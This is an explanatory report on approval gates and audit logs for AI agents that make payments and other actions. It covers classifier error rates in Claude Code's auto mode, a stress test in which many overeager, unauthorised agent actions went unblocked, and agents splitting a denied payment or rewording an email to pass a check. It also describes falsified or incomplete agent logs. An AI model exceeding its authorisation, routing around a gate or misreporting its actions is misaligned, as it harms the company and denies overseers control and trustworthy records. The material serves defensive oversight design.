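*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) examines decisions in which the two kinds of error have different costs. The best choice has the lowest expected cost, even if it treats a case as belonging to the less likely class. In Elkan's example, a bank can reasonably refuse a large credit card purchase that is most likely legitimate. Without a reviewer, the payment example is the same kind of problem, and its cut-off of 0.5% means refusing payments that have a 99.5% chance of being legitimate.

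In Elkan's illustration, a bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent purchase and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. Approving a purchase costs the bank the full amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of the amount if it is legitimate. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 purchase if the chance of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $10,000 purchase if the chance is above 2.1%. The cut-off never falls below about 2%, because the profit on a legitimate purchase also grows with its size.

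Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A company could make this mistake by counting the $10,000 twice, as a loss when a fraudulent payment runs and as a gain when the gate stops one. The error would roughly halve the cut-off for denying payments without review. In the payment table, the starting point is an honest payment made on time, and every cost is measured from it.

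Elkan also shows how to correct a scorer that learned from data with too many frauds. If a third of the training cases were fraudulent but only one in 1,000 of the company's payments is, a score of 50% corresponds to a real probability of about 0.2%. If the company compared the raw 50% with a denial cut-off of 4.2%, it would stop a payment that it should only have checked. The correction assumes that frauds in the training data and in the company's payments differ only in how common they are.

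Errors in p that this correction doesn't remove can change the best cut-off. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A company with enough past cases could test several cut-offs on them and use the one with the lowest cost, instead of relying on the formula's exact value.

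### When reviewers run out of time

The formula assumes that the company can buy as many reviews as it wants at $5 each. In the earlier example of 10,010 payments a month, the scorer sent 509 to reviewers. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take about 85 hours. If the clerk has only 30 hours, the clerk can review only 180 of the 509 payments, and the gate has to select which ones to send.

A system can have a limit on the share of cases it may hand over to people, instead of a penalty for each hand-over. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) traces this version of the problem to work by Chow in 1957. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that the penalty is hard to define in some applications, and analyses two alternatives. In one, the company sets the highest acceptable error rate for the cases that software decides alone, and the system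 hands over as few cases as possible within that limit. In the other, the company sets the share of cases that software must decide, and the system minimises the errors within that share.

For the invoice gate, the company can raise c until the queue fits the available hours. The extra cost represents the value of checking another payment in the same ten minutes. Raising c to $20 narrows the careful clerk's band from 0.067–4.2% to 0.23–2.8%, so the gate runs some of the safest payments previously queued, and denies some of the riskiest, without review.

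This differs from the common practice of sending people the actions with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use their scores to rank tool calls for a limited review budget. Reviewing the highest scores first is right if the gate cannot deny an action by itself. If it can, denial already protects the company from the riskiest payments at a cost of no more than $50 each. A careful review then saves the most when running and denying a payment would cost about the same. It saves about $39 on a payment with a 0.5% chance of fraud, but only $23 at 2% and $3 at 0.1%.

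A lower threshold can also make reviews worse. The detection rate of Anthropic's testers fell from 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the payment costs, a 17% rate makes review worthwhile only in the band from 0.35% to 0.53%, and at 5% no payment would be worth reviewing. If tiredness caused the drop, a company that lowered its threshold to catch more fraud could send its clerk so many payments that none of the reviews was worth doing.

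### Auto mode's two stages

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, for its quick first stage alone and for both stages together. They show how a stricter or looser setting affects both types of error. An action is overeager if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
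| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. On average, the first stage alone would catch 9.3 of the harmful actions and raise about 849 false alarms. Adding the second stage would cut the false alarms to about 40, but the system would then catch only 8.3 of the harmful actions. The share of blocked actions that are harmful would rise from about one in 92 to one in six.

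Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on the possible loss. If a person reviewed every flagged action, at the costs in the payment example, the second stage would save about $4,900 in reviews and mistaken rejections. It would be worth having only if a harmful action cost less than about $5,200 with the careful clerk, or about $34,000 with the inattentive clerk, who would probably have approved the additional action anyway. A company with careful reviewers should therefore prefer the noisier classifier for $10,000 payments.

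In auto mode, no person reads the flags. After a blocked action, the agent usually only has to retry, until the session reaches its limit of 20 blocks. At a false positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 actions on average. At 0.4% it would take about 5,000, so the second stage allows the agent to work for hours without interruption.

The catches and false alarms in this example come from different datasets. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actual tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or somebody had flagged later, so the set leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed. With 52 cases, the true miss rate for actions of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who carefully check every action.

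### A stress test with ambiguous requests

In an independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher miss rate. They gave an agent in auto mode 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting old code branches. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. For each request, a fixed policy determined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

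The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of these, 142 went beyond what the user had authorised, and auto mode let 115 of them run, a miss rate of 81%. Auto mode also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, or about 20%. Another language model labelled which actions were authorised, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44.

Much of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes from the choice of cases. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, often with similar names, so that a reasonable reading of the request could lead to the wrong one. They call it a stress test and say its rate is not directly comparable with Anthropic's. An accounts department would have a similar problem if it asked an agent to "pay the outstanding Smith invoice" and had two suppliers called Smith.

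Gaps in the classifier's coverage explain some of the rest. About 37% of the actions were of a type that auto mode runs without consulting the classifier, so changing its threshold could not have stopped the 51 of these that were unauthorised. Among the 160 actions that did reach the classifier, it missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones.

The classifier was stricter when more was at stake, in line with the cost formula. On live systems, auto mode missed 75% of unauthorised actions and blocked 35% of authorised ones, compared with 88% and 9% on less important systems. A gate that can only run or deny actions will make one error or the other. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of denying the action, which in effect adds an escalation band.

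The test used one model and the version of auto mode available in April 2026, which Anthropic has since changed. It gives no estimate of how often auto mode fails in ordinary work. The results suggest that companies should measure a gate's error rates on their own requests, especially ambiguous ones, before using a published rate in the formula.

### Rules that no score can override

Many gates use fixed rules alongside the thresholds. A rule might deny any payment to a country under sanctions, or escalate the first payment to a changed account however low its score. Other rules let some actions, such as reading a file, run without a score.

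One argument for such rules is that a score can be badly wrong in the cases that matter. If a forged email has led to a change in the supplier's record, a scorer that misses the forgery may let the payment run, but a rule based on the date of the last account change would still send it to the clerk. An attacker can study a scorer and adjust a request until it scores low enough to avoid review, but the fraudster in this example cannot get paid without changing the account number, which triggers the rule.

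Rules also suit losses that a company cannot sensibly price. The formula treats a certain loss of $100 and a one-in-a-million chance of losing $100 million as equal, although the larger loss could bankrupt the company. Rules suit illegal actions too, regardless of their expected cost.

The argument against fixed rules is that they cannot take context into account. A rule that denied every payment to a changed account would also block payments to suppliers who had really changed banks. Fraudsters can also get around a simple limit, for example by submitting an invoice for $9,900 when only payments above $10,000 go to a person. Exceptions tend to accumulate until nobody can predict how the rules will interact. Anthropic concedes that its list of permission rules that are too broad to keep in auto mode will always be incomplete.

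If a rule denies or escalates too many actions, it delays legitimate work and the people affected will complain. A rule that allows too much lets harmful actions run unchecked, possibly without anyone noticing. In Ji and colleagues' test, the unchecked actions ran because a fixed rule permitted them, not because of a bad score. Companies should therefore require stronger evidence before adding a rule that allows actions without scoring them.

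The cost formula can help decide whether a rule is worthwhile. Suppose a company makes 300 payments of $10,000 to newly changed accounts each year and sends all of them to the careful clerk. The reviews and mistaken rejections cost about $1,800 a year. The clerk prevents an average annual loss of $5,400 if 0.2% of the payments are fraudulent, or $54,000 if 2% are. The rule saves more than it costs in both cases, so the company can adopt it without a scorer and use scores for the payments the rule does not cover.

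### Thresholds that adapt

A company may want to relax its approval gate as an agent builds up a good record and tighten it after a failure. *Pre-Action Risk-Graded Assurance for Agent Interactions* (Zagarella, 2026) proposes an optional method for doing this. The document is not a standard but an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. Zagarella submitted it as an individual on 24 August 2026, and it expires on 25 February 2027.

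The method changes how much assurance an action needs before it can run. For an agent's actions, the levels range from running alone, through a draft that a person confirms, to waiting for a person's authorisation. The system checks the agent's finished work and adjusts the level for each class of action:

- After a single failed check, the required level rises by one step at once.
- When the share of passed checks stays above an upper limit for a set number of review periods, the level may fall by one step.
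- When the share lies between a lower and an upper limit, the level stays where it is.

The gap between the two limits keeps the level from switching back and forth with every small change in the record. An item that fails its check also goes back to the agent to be redone and needs more assurance on the next attempt.

In an invented example, an invoice agent pays known suppliers without review, and a clerk checks the payments each Friday. One Friday the clerk finds a payment to the wrong account. From then on, a person must confirm every payment of that type. If at least 99% of the checks pass for eight weeks in a row, the agent may again pay known suppliers without review.

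Zagarella justifies the uneven speeds by arguing that a missed harmful action usually costs much more than a period of unnecessary checking. In the payment example, a fraud that the careful clerk could have stopped costs $9,000 on average, as much as 1,500 needless reviews at $6 each.

The method works best for failures that are common enough to count. If 0.2% of payments to changed accounts are fraudulent, a run of 500 such payments has a 37% chance of containing no fraud. Skipping review would still be a mistake, because 0.2% is three times the careful clerk's escalation cut-off. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that cut-off, the company would need about 4,500 payments without fraud, which would take 15 years at 300 payments a year. Two months of correct invoice matching is evidence that an agent can match invoices, but very little evidence of how often fraudsters will write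 to it.

Adaptive thresholds also create a new risk, because an attacker who can insert false passes into the record can give the agent more freedom than its real results justify. The draft requires the system to check the record for tampering before using it, and to treat every result in a damaged record as a failure. This does not protect against a fraudster who sends small, genuine invoices for a year and then changes the account number on a large one.

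If the threshold tightens quickly, a mistaken alarm can send hundreds of harmless payments to the clerk, who may miss a larger share of the bad ones as the queue grows. Zagarella acknowledges that recovery from a false failure can be disproportionately slow if the waiting period is too long, and recommends matching the period to the severity of the possible harm. The draft leaves the limits and periods to each company and reports no test of the method. A cautious company could let the threshold adapt for routine payments but always require a phone call before the agent pays a changed account, however good its recent results.

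## What a decision record contains and how the log is protected

A good decision record lets someone who was not there work out what the agent proposed, why the gate held it, what the reviewer knew and whether the money moved. If each entry carries a hash, a short code calculated from its contents and the entry before it, later changes are detectable, but only if someone outside the company keeps a copy of the latest hash. Even then, the log may contain entries that were false from the start or omit some payments. The company can find some of these faults by comparing its log with the bank's records.

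### The fields of a record

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Exact proposed action | Whom did the agent propose to pay, how much, and into which account? |
| Agent and model version | Which software made the proposal? |
| Evidence used | Where did the new account number come from? |
| Score and scorer version | How risky did the payment look, and by which formula? |
| Threshold and policy in force | Which rules applied at that moment? |
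| Disposition | Did the gate run, flag, escalate or deny the payment? |
| Reviewer's identity | Who decided, and did that person have the authority? |
| Reviewer's screen and time spent | Could the reviewer have noticed a problem? |
| Reason given | What did the reviewer claim to have checked? |
| Execution result | What did the bank do? |

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if no relevant log entry contains a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system complied, however many other events it contains. Suppose a company requires its clerks to phone the supplier before they approve a changed account, but its records have no place for the call. Neither the company nor an auditor can later tell from those records whether the clerks followed the rule.

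A decision record must include the scorer and policy versions because both change. A payment that would breach today's threshold may have been within the limit when the gate let it run. Without the old threshold, an auditor could wrongly conclude that the gate had failed to apply its rules.

The reviewer's screen is harder to preserve. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends saving the full context of a decision before notifying the reviewer. If the company rebuilds the screen later from current data, the rebuilt screen may show a warning that the reviewer never saw. AWS also recommends logging when the system notified the reviewer and when the reviewer answered. The time between the two can include breaks and other work, so the record should also show when the reviewer opened the request.

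Separate fields also make a log easier to search. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) compared searches of structured fields with plain text searches on artificial agent logs. In searches for rulings by safety checks, every result from the structured search was relevant, compared with only 1.3% from the text search.

### A complete record for the supplier payment

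Software cannot go back and fill in blanks in an append-only log. The record of one payment is therefore a series of entries that share a case number, as in this invented example:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| **Proposal**, 10 September 2026, 10:02:11 | Case 4471. Pay $10,000.00 to Hartley Paper, account ending 7718 (previously 2046), for invoice 3391. Invoice agent version 3.2, with the exact model version. Evidence: the invoice, the purchase order, and an email of 8 September giving the new bank details, marked "sender not verified". |
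| **Ruling**, 10:02:12 | Probability of fraud 0.02, from scorer version 5. Policy version 14: escalate above 0.067%, deny above 4.2%, and always escalate the first payment to a changed account. Disposition: escalate. |
| **Hold**, 10:02:12 | Request sent to the accounts team. Expires unpaid on 11 September at 17:00. |
| **Approval**, 10:52:30 | Reviewer: Dana Okafor, accounts clerk, signed in with a hardware key. Screen opened at 10:40:05, copy attached. Reason: "Called the number we had before the change. Their finance manager read out the account number and it matches." Covers this exact payment, once. |
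| **Release**, 10:52:31 | Payment service sends the instruction to the bank with reference 4471. |
| **Result**, 10:52:33 | Bank accepts the instruction and returns its own reference, B-90127. |
| **Settlement**, 11 September, 08:00 | Bank statement shows $10,000.00 paid to the account ending 7718. |

The clerk had the screen open for 12 minutes and 25 seconds, which was long enough for a phone call but does not prove that the clerk made one. A phone company record of a call to the supplier's number during that time would support the reason given.

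The record also needs stronger evidence of the clerk's approval than a name in text. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend that an approval carry a cryptographic signature tying the approver to the specific action. TechRadar's *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents* proposes using a physical security key. Its author works for Yubico, which sells such keys. A signature from a security key is good evidence that somebody with the clerk's key approved this payment, but not that the person read the screen.

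### Proposal, hold, approval and execution

The seven entries record different events, and an auditor should not infer one from another. A proposal shows only what the agent asked for. An approval does not show that money moved, because the bank may have refused the instruction, the payment service may have crashed, or the approval may have expired before anyone used it. The bank's acceptance is only a promise to process the payment, so the settlement entry is the earliest evidence in this record that money left the account.

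An auditor has to check the bank statement to establish that a held payment was never made, because the hold itself does not show this. The agent could have reached the bank by another route or proposed the payment again under another case number. A colleague could also have paid the invoice by hand after the supplier complained.

The record should also include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, fails a policy check, changes the text and gets approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approved email, an auditor cannot tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the policy. For the same reason, an invoice log should show that the gate denied a $10,000 payment before the agent proposed two payments of $5,000.

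Arslan (2026), in *Janus*, describes a system that writes the proposal, the ruling and any human answer to permanent storage before it releases a payment. If a crash leaves a release entry without a result, the system resends the instruction with the same reference number, so that a bank that recognises the number will not pay twice.

Arslan also found a serious fault in the system. It had linked each approval to an attempt rather than to the exact proposal, so a person's approval of a payment of 100 could count for one of 1,000,000. The system had passed its own audit because the audit checked each ruling separately, and each looked correct. An auditor therefore has to compare the proposal, the approval and the release with one another. A draft on authorisation evidence, submitted like Zagarella's to the IETF standards body, supports this comparison by pairing a permit that specifies the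 request the system authorised with a closure record that specifies the request it sent.

It also matters which program wrote the approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes a hypothetical company whose policy requires a person to approve every email that sends an attachment to an outside address. The agent's chat window logged a confirmation for one such email, but the separate server that issues permissions had no record of one. Zhao concludes that, if the server's log is complete, the email broke the policy. The confirmation shows only that the agent's software recorded a click under the user's account.

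### Reasons written afterwards

After a fraud, a manager may ask the agent why it trusted the new account number. The agent's model will probably give a fluent answer, but that answer is not evidence of why the agent acted. The model has no stored memory of the decision, so it writes a likely explanation from the text of the case. A different model that had no part in the decision could write an equally convincing explanation from the same text.

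A false record would also lead to a false explanation. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) edited 14 records to include a sentence that the agent's model had never produced. When they gave each record to the same model and asked what had happened in the run, it quoted the invented sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

An explanation written before the action is a little more useful, because the agent could not have adapted it to the outcome, but it may still leave out what influenced the model. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the model's reasoning from their records. They argue that its form changes between providers and versions, that it raises privacy and intellectual property problems, and that some contracts may forbid storing it. AWS, by contrast, recommends showing the reasoning to the reviewer. If the clerk saw the agent's explanation, the record should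 include it as part of the screen, since it may have influenced the clerk even if it was wrong.

The agent's inputs and exact version are better evidence. The company can use them to rerun the agent on the same case several times, with and without the email. If the agent proposes the new account only when it has read the email, the email very likely caused the proposal. The company cannot run this test if the provider has withdrawn that version of the model.

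The gate's ruling is easier to explain if it comes from fixed rules. Anyone can confirm from the record that 0.02 is above 0.067% and below 4.2%. Arslan's system lets an auditor recalculate every ruling from the log alone, without rerunning a language model.

### Published field lists compared

Zagarella's draft recommends six fields for each check and includes two optional ones. The recommended fields record a reference to the action, its type, the risk value and the method used to determine it, the level of assurance required, whether the action met that level, and an indication that the check came before the action. The table compares these fields with the AWS guidance and with Bindschaedler and colleagues' design.

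| Field | Zagarella | AWS | Bindschaedler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact proposed action | By reference | Yes | Yes |
| Agent and model version | No | No | Agent and tool versions |
| Evidence used | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score and scorer version | Yes | No | No |
| Threshold and policy | Required level only | No | Policy version |
| Disposition | Whether the action met the requirement | Escalations | Yes |
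| Reviewer's identity | Accountable person, optional | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer's screen and time spent | No | Context, notification and response times | Prompt and approval time |
| Reason given | No | Yes | No |
| Execution result | No | In separate logs | Yes |

An auditor who had only Zagarella's fields could confirm that the $10,000 payment needed a person's approval and received it. The auditor could not tell whether the reviewer made a phone call or just clicked "approve" after two seconds, or whether the bank paid. The outcome field can point to other evidence, so a company could attach the clerk's approval there, but the draft does not require this. The strength of Zagarella's list is that it includes the score, which the other two lists omit.

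Another draft, AIMS, sets minimum audit fields for agents. A related IETF draft lists these as the agent's identity, the person it acts for, the tool, the action requested, the decision, the time, a case identifier, the risk state, and any later withdrawal of permission. Zhao points out that the action requested does not have to include details such as the recipient. A payment log could therefore meet the minimum without containing the account number, which is the most important detail when an account has changed.

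### Hashes and hash chains

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, called its hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. The same data always gives the same hash, while changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

The software must write a record in the same form each time it calculates the hash. If one program puts the amount before the account number and another puts it after, the hashes will differ even though the facts agree. Bindschaedler and colleagues prevent these false alarms by using a data format that fixes the order of fields and the form of numbers.

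A hash stored beside each record gives little protection on its own, since anyone who can change the record can also replace its hash. In a hash chain, each entry's hash covers both the entry and the previous entry's hash. A toy version, simple enough to check by hand, starts from 0 and calculates each new hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the payment amount, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. This toy would be useless for security, because anyone could find another amount with the same hash.

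| | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original amount | $400 | $10,000 | $250 |
| Original hash | 12 | 93 | 28 |
| Altered amount | $400 | $1,000 | $250 |
| Recalculated hash | 12 | 17 | 78 |

For record 2, 12 × 7 + 10,000 = 10,084, which leaves a remainder of 93. Suppose an employee changes the amount in record 2 to $1,000. A checker who recalculates the hash gets 17, which doesn't match the 93 in the log. If the employee also replaces the 93 with 17, the mismatch moves to record 3, whose stored hash is 28 but should now be 78. To hide the change, the employee has to replace the hash of every later record as well.

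*aiAuthZ* (2026), a system for authorising agents' actions, uses this kind of chain with SHA-256 and numbers its entries. Its checking program recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first fault: a gap in the numbers, a link that does not match the previous entry, or an entry whose contents do not match its hash.

Linked hashes are much older than AI agents. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces them to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps. It credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that prevents an attacker who takes over a machine from secretly changing log entries written before the attack.

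### An outside copy of the latest hash

Someone who controls the whole log can defeat a hash chain. In the toy example, the company's administrator can change record 2 and then replace both later hashes, so that the log reads 12, 17, 78. Every link is then correct, and nothing in the log shows that it ever read 12, 93, 28. The administrator can also delete record 3, because records 1 and 2 still form a valid chain.

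An outsider who kept the original final hash, 28, can detect both changes, because the rewritten chain ends in 78 and the shortened one in 93. The outsider needs only this number, not the payments, so the company could email it to its auditor every evening without revealing anything confidential. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) states more generally that an append-only log inside the operator's own systems still requires others to trust the operator.

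The outside copy protects only the entries that existed when the company sent it. If the company sends a hash at midnight, the administrator has fourteen hours to rewrite the record of a payment made at 10 a.m. Sending hashes more often shortens this period.

The outsider also has to check the log against the copy. Crosby and Wallach (2009) point out in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. They also consider an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. To catch this, auditors have to compare the hashes they received, or the operator has to publish each hash where everyone can see it.

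A company that wants a neutral party can use a timestamping service or a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. Bindschaedler and colleagues estimate that logging 100,000 events on a low-cost blockchain would cost $2.30 if one hash were stored for every 100 events. They consider a blockchain worthwhile mainly when two organisations are in dispute and never agreed on whom to trust. For internal audits, they think a hash chain on storage that prevents overwriting is enough. An auditor chosen in advance can often use a timestamping service more cheaply than a blockchain.

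### Merkle trees and proofs of inclusion

A long chain is slow to check. To confirm that the $10,000 payment belongs to a chain of a million records, an auditor who holds only the final hash has to obtain the contents or hashes of all the records after the payment and recalculate every link from there.

A Merkle tree shortens the proof by combining hashes in pairs. With four records, the software hashes each record, then combines the first two hashes into one and the last two into another. It then combines those two into a single hash, called the root, which changes if any record changes.

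To prove that record 2 is in the tree (an inclusion proof), the company gives the auditor the record, the hash of record 1 and the combined hash of records 3 and 4. The auditor hashes record 2, combines the result with the hash of record 1, and combines that with the hash of records 3 and 4. If the result matches the root the auditor already holds, record 2 was in the log when the company created that root.

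Proving that a record is in a log of four takes two additional hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. A log of a million records needs about 20 (2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576), which take up 640 bytes with SHA-256. Crosby and Wallach found that their prototype could use 3 KB of data to prove that a particular event was in a log of 80 million, while a hash chain might need 800 MB.

Their trees also make it possible to prove that today's log contains everything from yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. An auditor who keeps only yesterday's root can use this proof to detect a rewritten history without downloading the log.

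Certificate Transparency applies the same idea to the certificates that browsers use to verify websites. Under IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), public logs record certificates so that anyone can look for wrongly issued ones. A log issues a signed timestamp for a certificate, and anyone who has seen the timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof. According to an earlier IETF draft, failure to supply the proof is evidence that the log has not worked correctly. A bank that held such a timestamp for an approval could likewise show that the company had later removed it from its log.

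Two recent proposals bring these methods to agents. *Right to History* (2026) applies Certificate Transparency's design to agents' actions at the operating-system level. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain events, group them into Merkle trees and place the roots on a blockchain. In their tests, mostly with artificial workloads, the full system added about 48 microseconds per event. It detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different people conflicting versions of the log, and raised no false alarms. They state that the system does not try to ensure the log is complete, because it can protect only the events that reach it.

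### Personal data in an append-only log

A full record contains personal data, including the clerk's name and working times, the supplier's contact person and perhaps a whole email. Data protection laws can require a company to delete such data, but an append-only log is supposed to keep everything, and deleting an entry would break the chain.

One answer is to keep personal data out of the chain. In *aiAuthZ*, the chain covers the decisions and the hashes of the encrypted contents, but not the encrypted contents themselves. When the retention period ends, the system erases the encrypted contents and adds an entry recording the erasure. The chain still verifies, and the log still shows what the gate decided about case 4471.

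Someone can sometimes recover the deleted data from the remaining hash by trying every possible value. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million possible values, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes to find the match. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to the data before hashing it, then deleting that number along with the data.

Erasure also destroys evidence. Once the company has deleted the copy of the clerk's screen, nobody can check whether it showed the warning about the unverified email. The company therefore has to estimate in advance how long after a payment a dispute could arise. Zhao suggests keeping only the fields an auditor needs to test a particular claim, and limiting who can access them and how long they are stored.

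Encryption can limit access to data the company keeps. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor investigating three payments out of a thousand can receive three keys and read nothing else. The protection ends if a court orders the company to hand over the key for a whole batch, because anyone with that key can derive the key for each event in it.

### False and missing entries

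An intact chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since they were added, but they may have been false from the start. If the agent copies a false account number from a fraudster's email, the log will preserve that number.

The program that writes the log can write false records. Dai and colleagues gave aider, an open-source programming agent, a hash chain over its own records and then made it falsify them. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added an invented sentence. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because the false records had not changed since aider wrote them.

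This can happen without bad intent. SWE-agent, another programming agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records lacked tool calls in 19 of 28 runs with one model, although each record looked complete.

Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log, but the framework itself wrote it, and the other thirteen kept no such log. The researchers used language models to make these assessments from the source code, and models from two companies gave the same result, that no framework passed.

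Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked language models and people whether someone had altered them. The most reliable model detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, detected 37% and wrongly flagged 10%.

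Zhao proves that no examination of an agent's log alone can show whether the agent left out an action. Suppose the log contains two payments, both with approval. The agent may have made only those two, or it may have made a third without approval and left it out. The log is the same in both cases. Signatures and outside copies of the hash do not help, because they cover only the entries that the agent's software submitted.

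Many systems sign their entries with a secret key so that others can check who wrote them, but the key can be stolen. Arslan acknowledges that anyone with the key in *Janus* can write a consistent false history. Hashes that the company sent to an outsider before the theft still protect the older entries, but no one can tell from the chain whether a new entry came from the thief or the company.

The key should at least be out of the agent's reach. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the host program signs a receipt for each tool call with a key that the model never receives. If the model reports a phone call to a supplier that it never made, it cannot produce a valid receipt for that call. The design uses the same secret key to sign and check receipts, so an outsider who could check a receipt could also forge one.

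### Comparing the log with the bank's records

A separate record that the agent's software cannot write to can expose both false and missing entries in the agent's log. In Dai and colleagues' experiment, a second program logged aider's actions on the computer and the messages between aider and its model. Comparing the two records revealed all 28 falsifications. In a later test, with rules fixed in advance and another company's model, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and reported no invented entries in 84 unaltered records. All the tasks were short programming jobs, and the method assumes that the operator of the second log is honest.

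For payments, the bank already keeps a second record. The company should compare the two in both directions, because starting from its own log would never reveal a payment that the log lacks:

| Company's log | Bank statement | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Same payment | The bank carried out the recorded instruction |
| Payment | Nothing | The bank refused it, the payment is still pending, or the entry is false |
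| Nothing | Payment | The agent bypassed the gate, the log lost the entry, or a person paid from the same account |
| Payment | Different amount or account | Something changed the instruction after the log entry |

The comparison works best if each payment includes its case number as a reference and the agent has its own login at the bank. In Zhao's constructed example, a mail server shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log contains only three. Nobody can tell who sent the fourth, because a person could have used the same account. A separate login for the agent would have shown whether the agent sent it.

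One unapproved payment on the bank statement disproves the claim that a clerk approves every payment to a changed account. Zhao adds that the approval log must be complete for that period. If the company lost an hour of approvals when it moved to a new server, a missing approval from that hour doesn't show that the clerk failed to approve the payment. To support the claim, the company has to match every such payment on the statement to an approval.

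The bank's records do not show which clerk approved a payment or whether the clerk phoned anyone. A bank statement also omits payments that the gate denied or the clerk rejected, so the log could be missing entries for them without creating a mismatch. The statement confirms only where the money went, so it will agree with the log even if the account belongs to a fraudster.

A mail server's log can confirm that the agent sent an email, and a cloud provider's log can confirm that it deleted a database. This evidence is weaker if the company runs the server itself, because the same administrator may be able to change both the server's log and the decision log. *Janus* has the same weakness because its software does not yet send hashes to an outside party, although its design includes this. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiver of an action attest a receipt for it. A bank could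 do this for each payment, which would give the company's auditor evidence that neither the agent nor the company had written.

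## What the log can show about whether the gate works

An accurate log shows how many actions the gate escalated and how many the reviewers approved, but a good gate and a bad one can produce the same counts. To tell them apart, a company needs facts that the gate does not record in normal operation. It can audit a random sample of the actions that ran, test its reviewers with fake requests, and investigate the payments they rejected.

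### Approval rates and other common figures

Suppose the gate escalates 2,000 payments in a month and the clerks reject 60, which gives an approval rate of 97%. Three very different departments could produce this figure:

| Reviewers | Harmful requests | Harmful, rejected | Harmless, rejected | Harmful, approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Inattentive | 400 | 54 | 6 | 346 |
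| Rejecting 3% at random | 60 | 2 | 58 | 58 |

The share of requests that reviewers reject is bd + (1 − b)f, where b is the share of requests that are harmful, d is the reviewer detection rate and f is the rate at which reviewers reject harmless requests. The log shows only this overall share, 3%, which is not enough to work out b, d and f.

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's March 2026 figures and 97% in its August figures. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have made fewer bad proposals. Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many people click through without reading. Its test with planted dangerous commands is much better evidence of this, because the researchers knew which requests should be rejected.

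OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that needed permission to leave the sandbox. OpenAI treats this high rate as a good sign for usability, since each denial interrupts the agent's work. It tests safety separately on artificial cases because its internal traffic contains too few dangerous actions.

Denials are just as ambiguous. Auto mode's classifier denied at least one action in about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto. False alarms alone could explain that figure, though Anthropic calls it evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's own tests, a session with 26 harmless actions has about a 10% chance of at least one denial.

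The same mistake can occur when software adjusts a gate automatically. *Hedwig* (2026) describes a research system for programming agents that learns how often a user wants to be asked. In one test, a simulated user's 95% approval rate led the system to skip its check of low-risk plans, although security-sensitive files could still trigger the check. The approval rate may be a fair guide to what the user prefers, but it is poor evidence of safety, because a user who approves everything without reading would also end up with fewer checks.

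Other common figures have similar problems:

| Figure in the log | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation |
|---|---|---|
| More escalations | Many suppliers changed banks | The agent is making strange proposals |
| Reviews of a few seconds | The screen makes easy cases clear | Clerks approve without reading |
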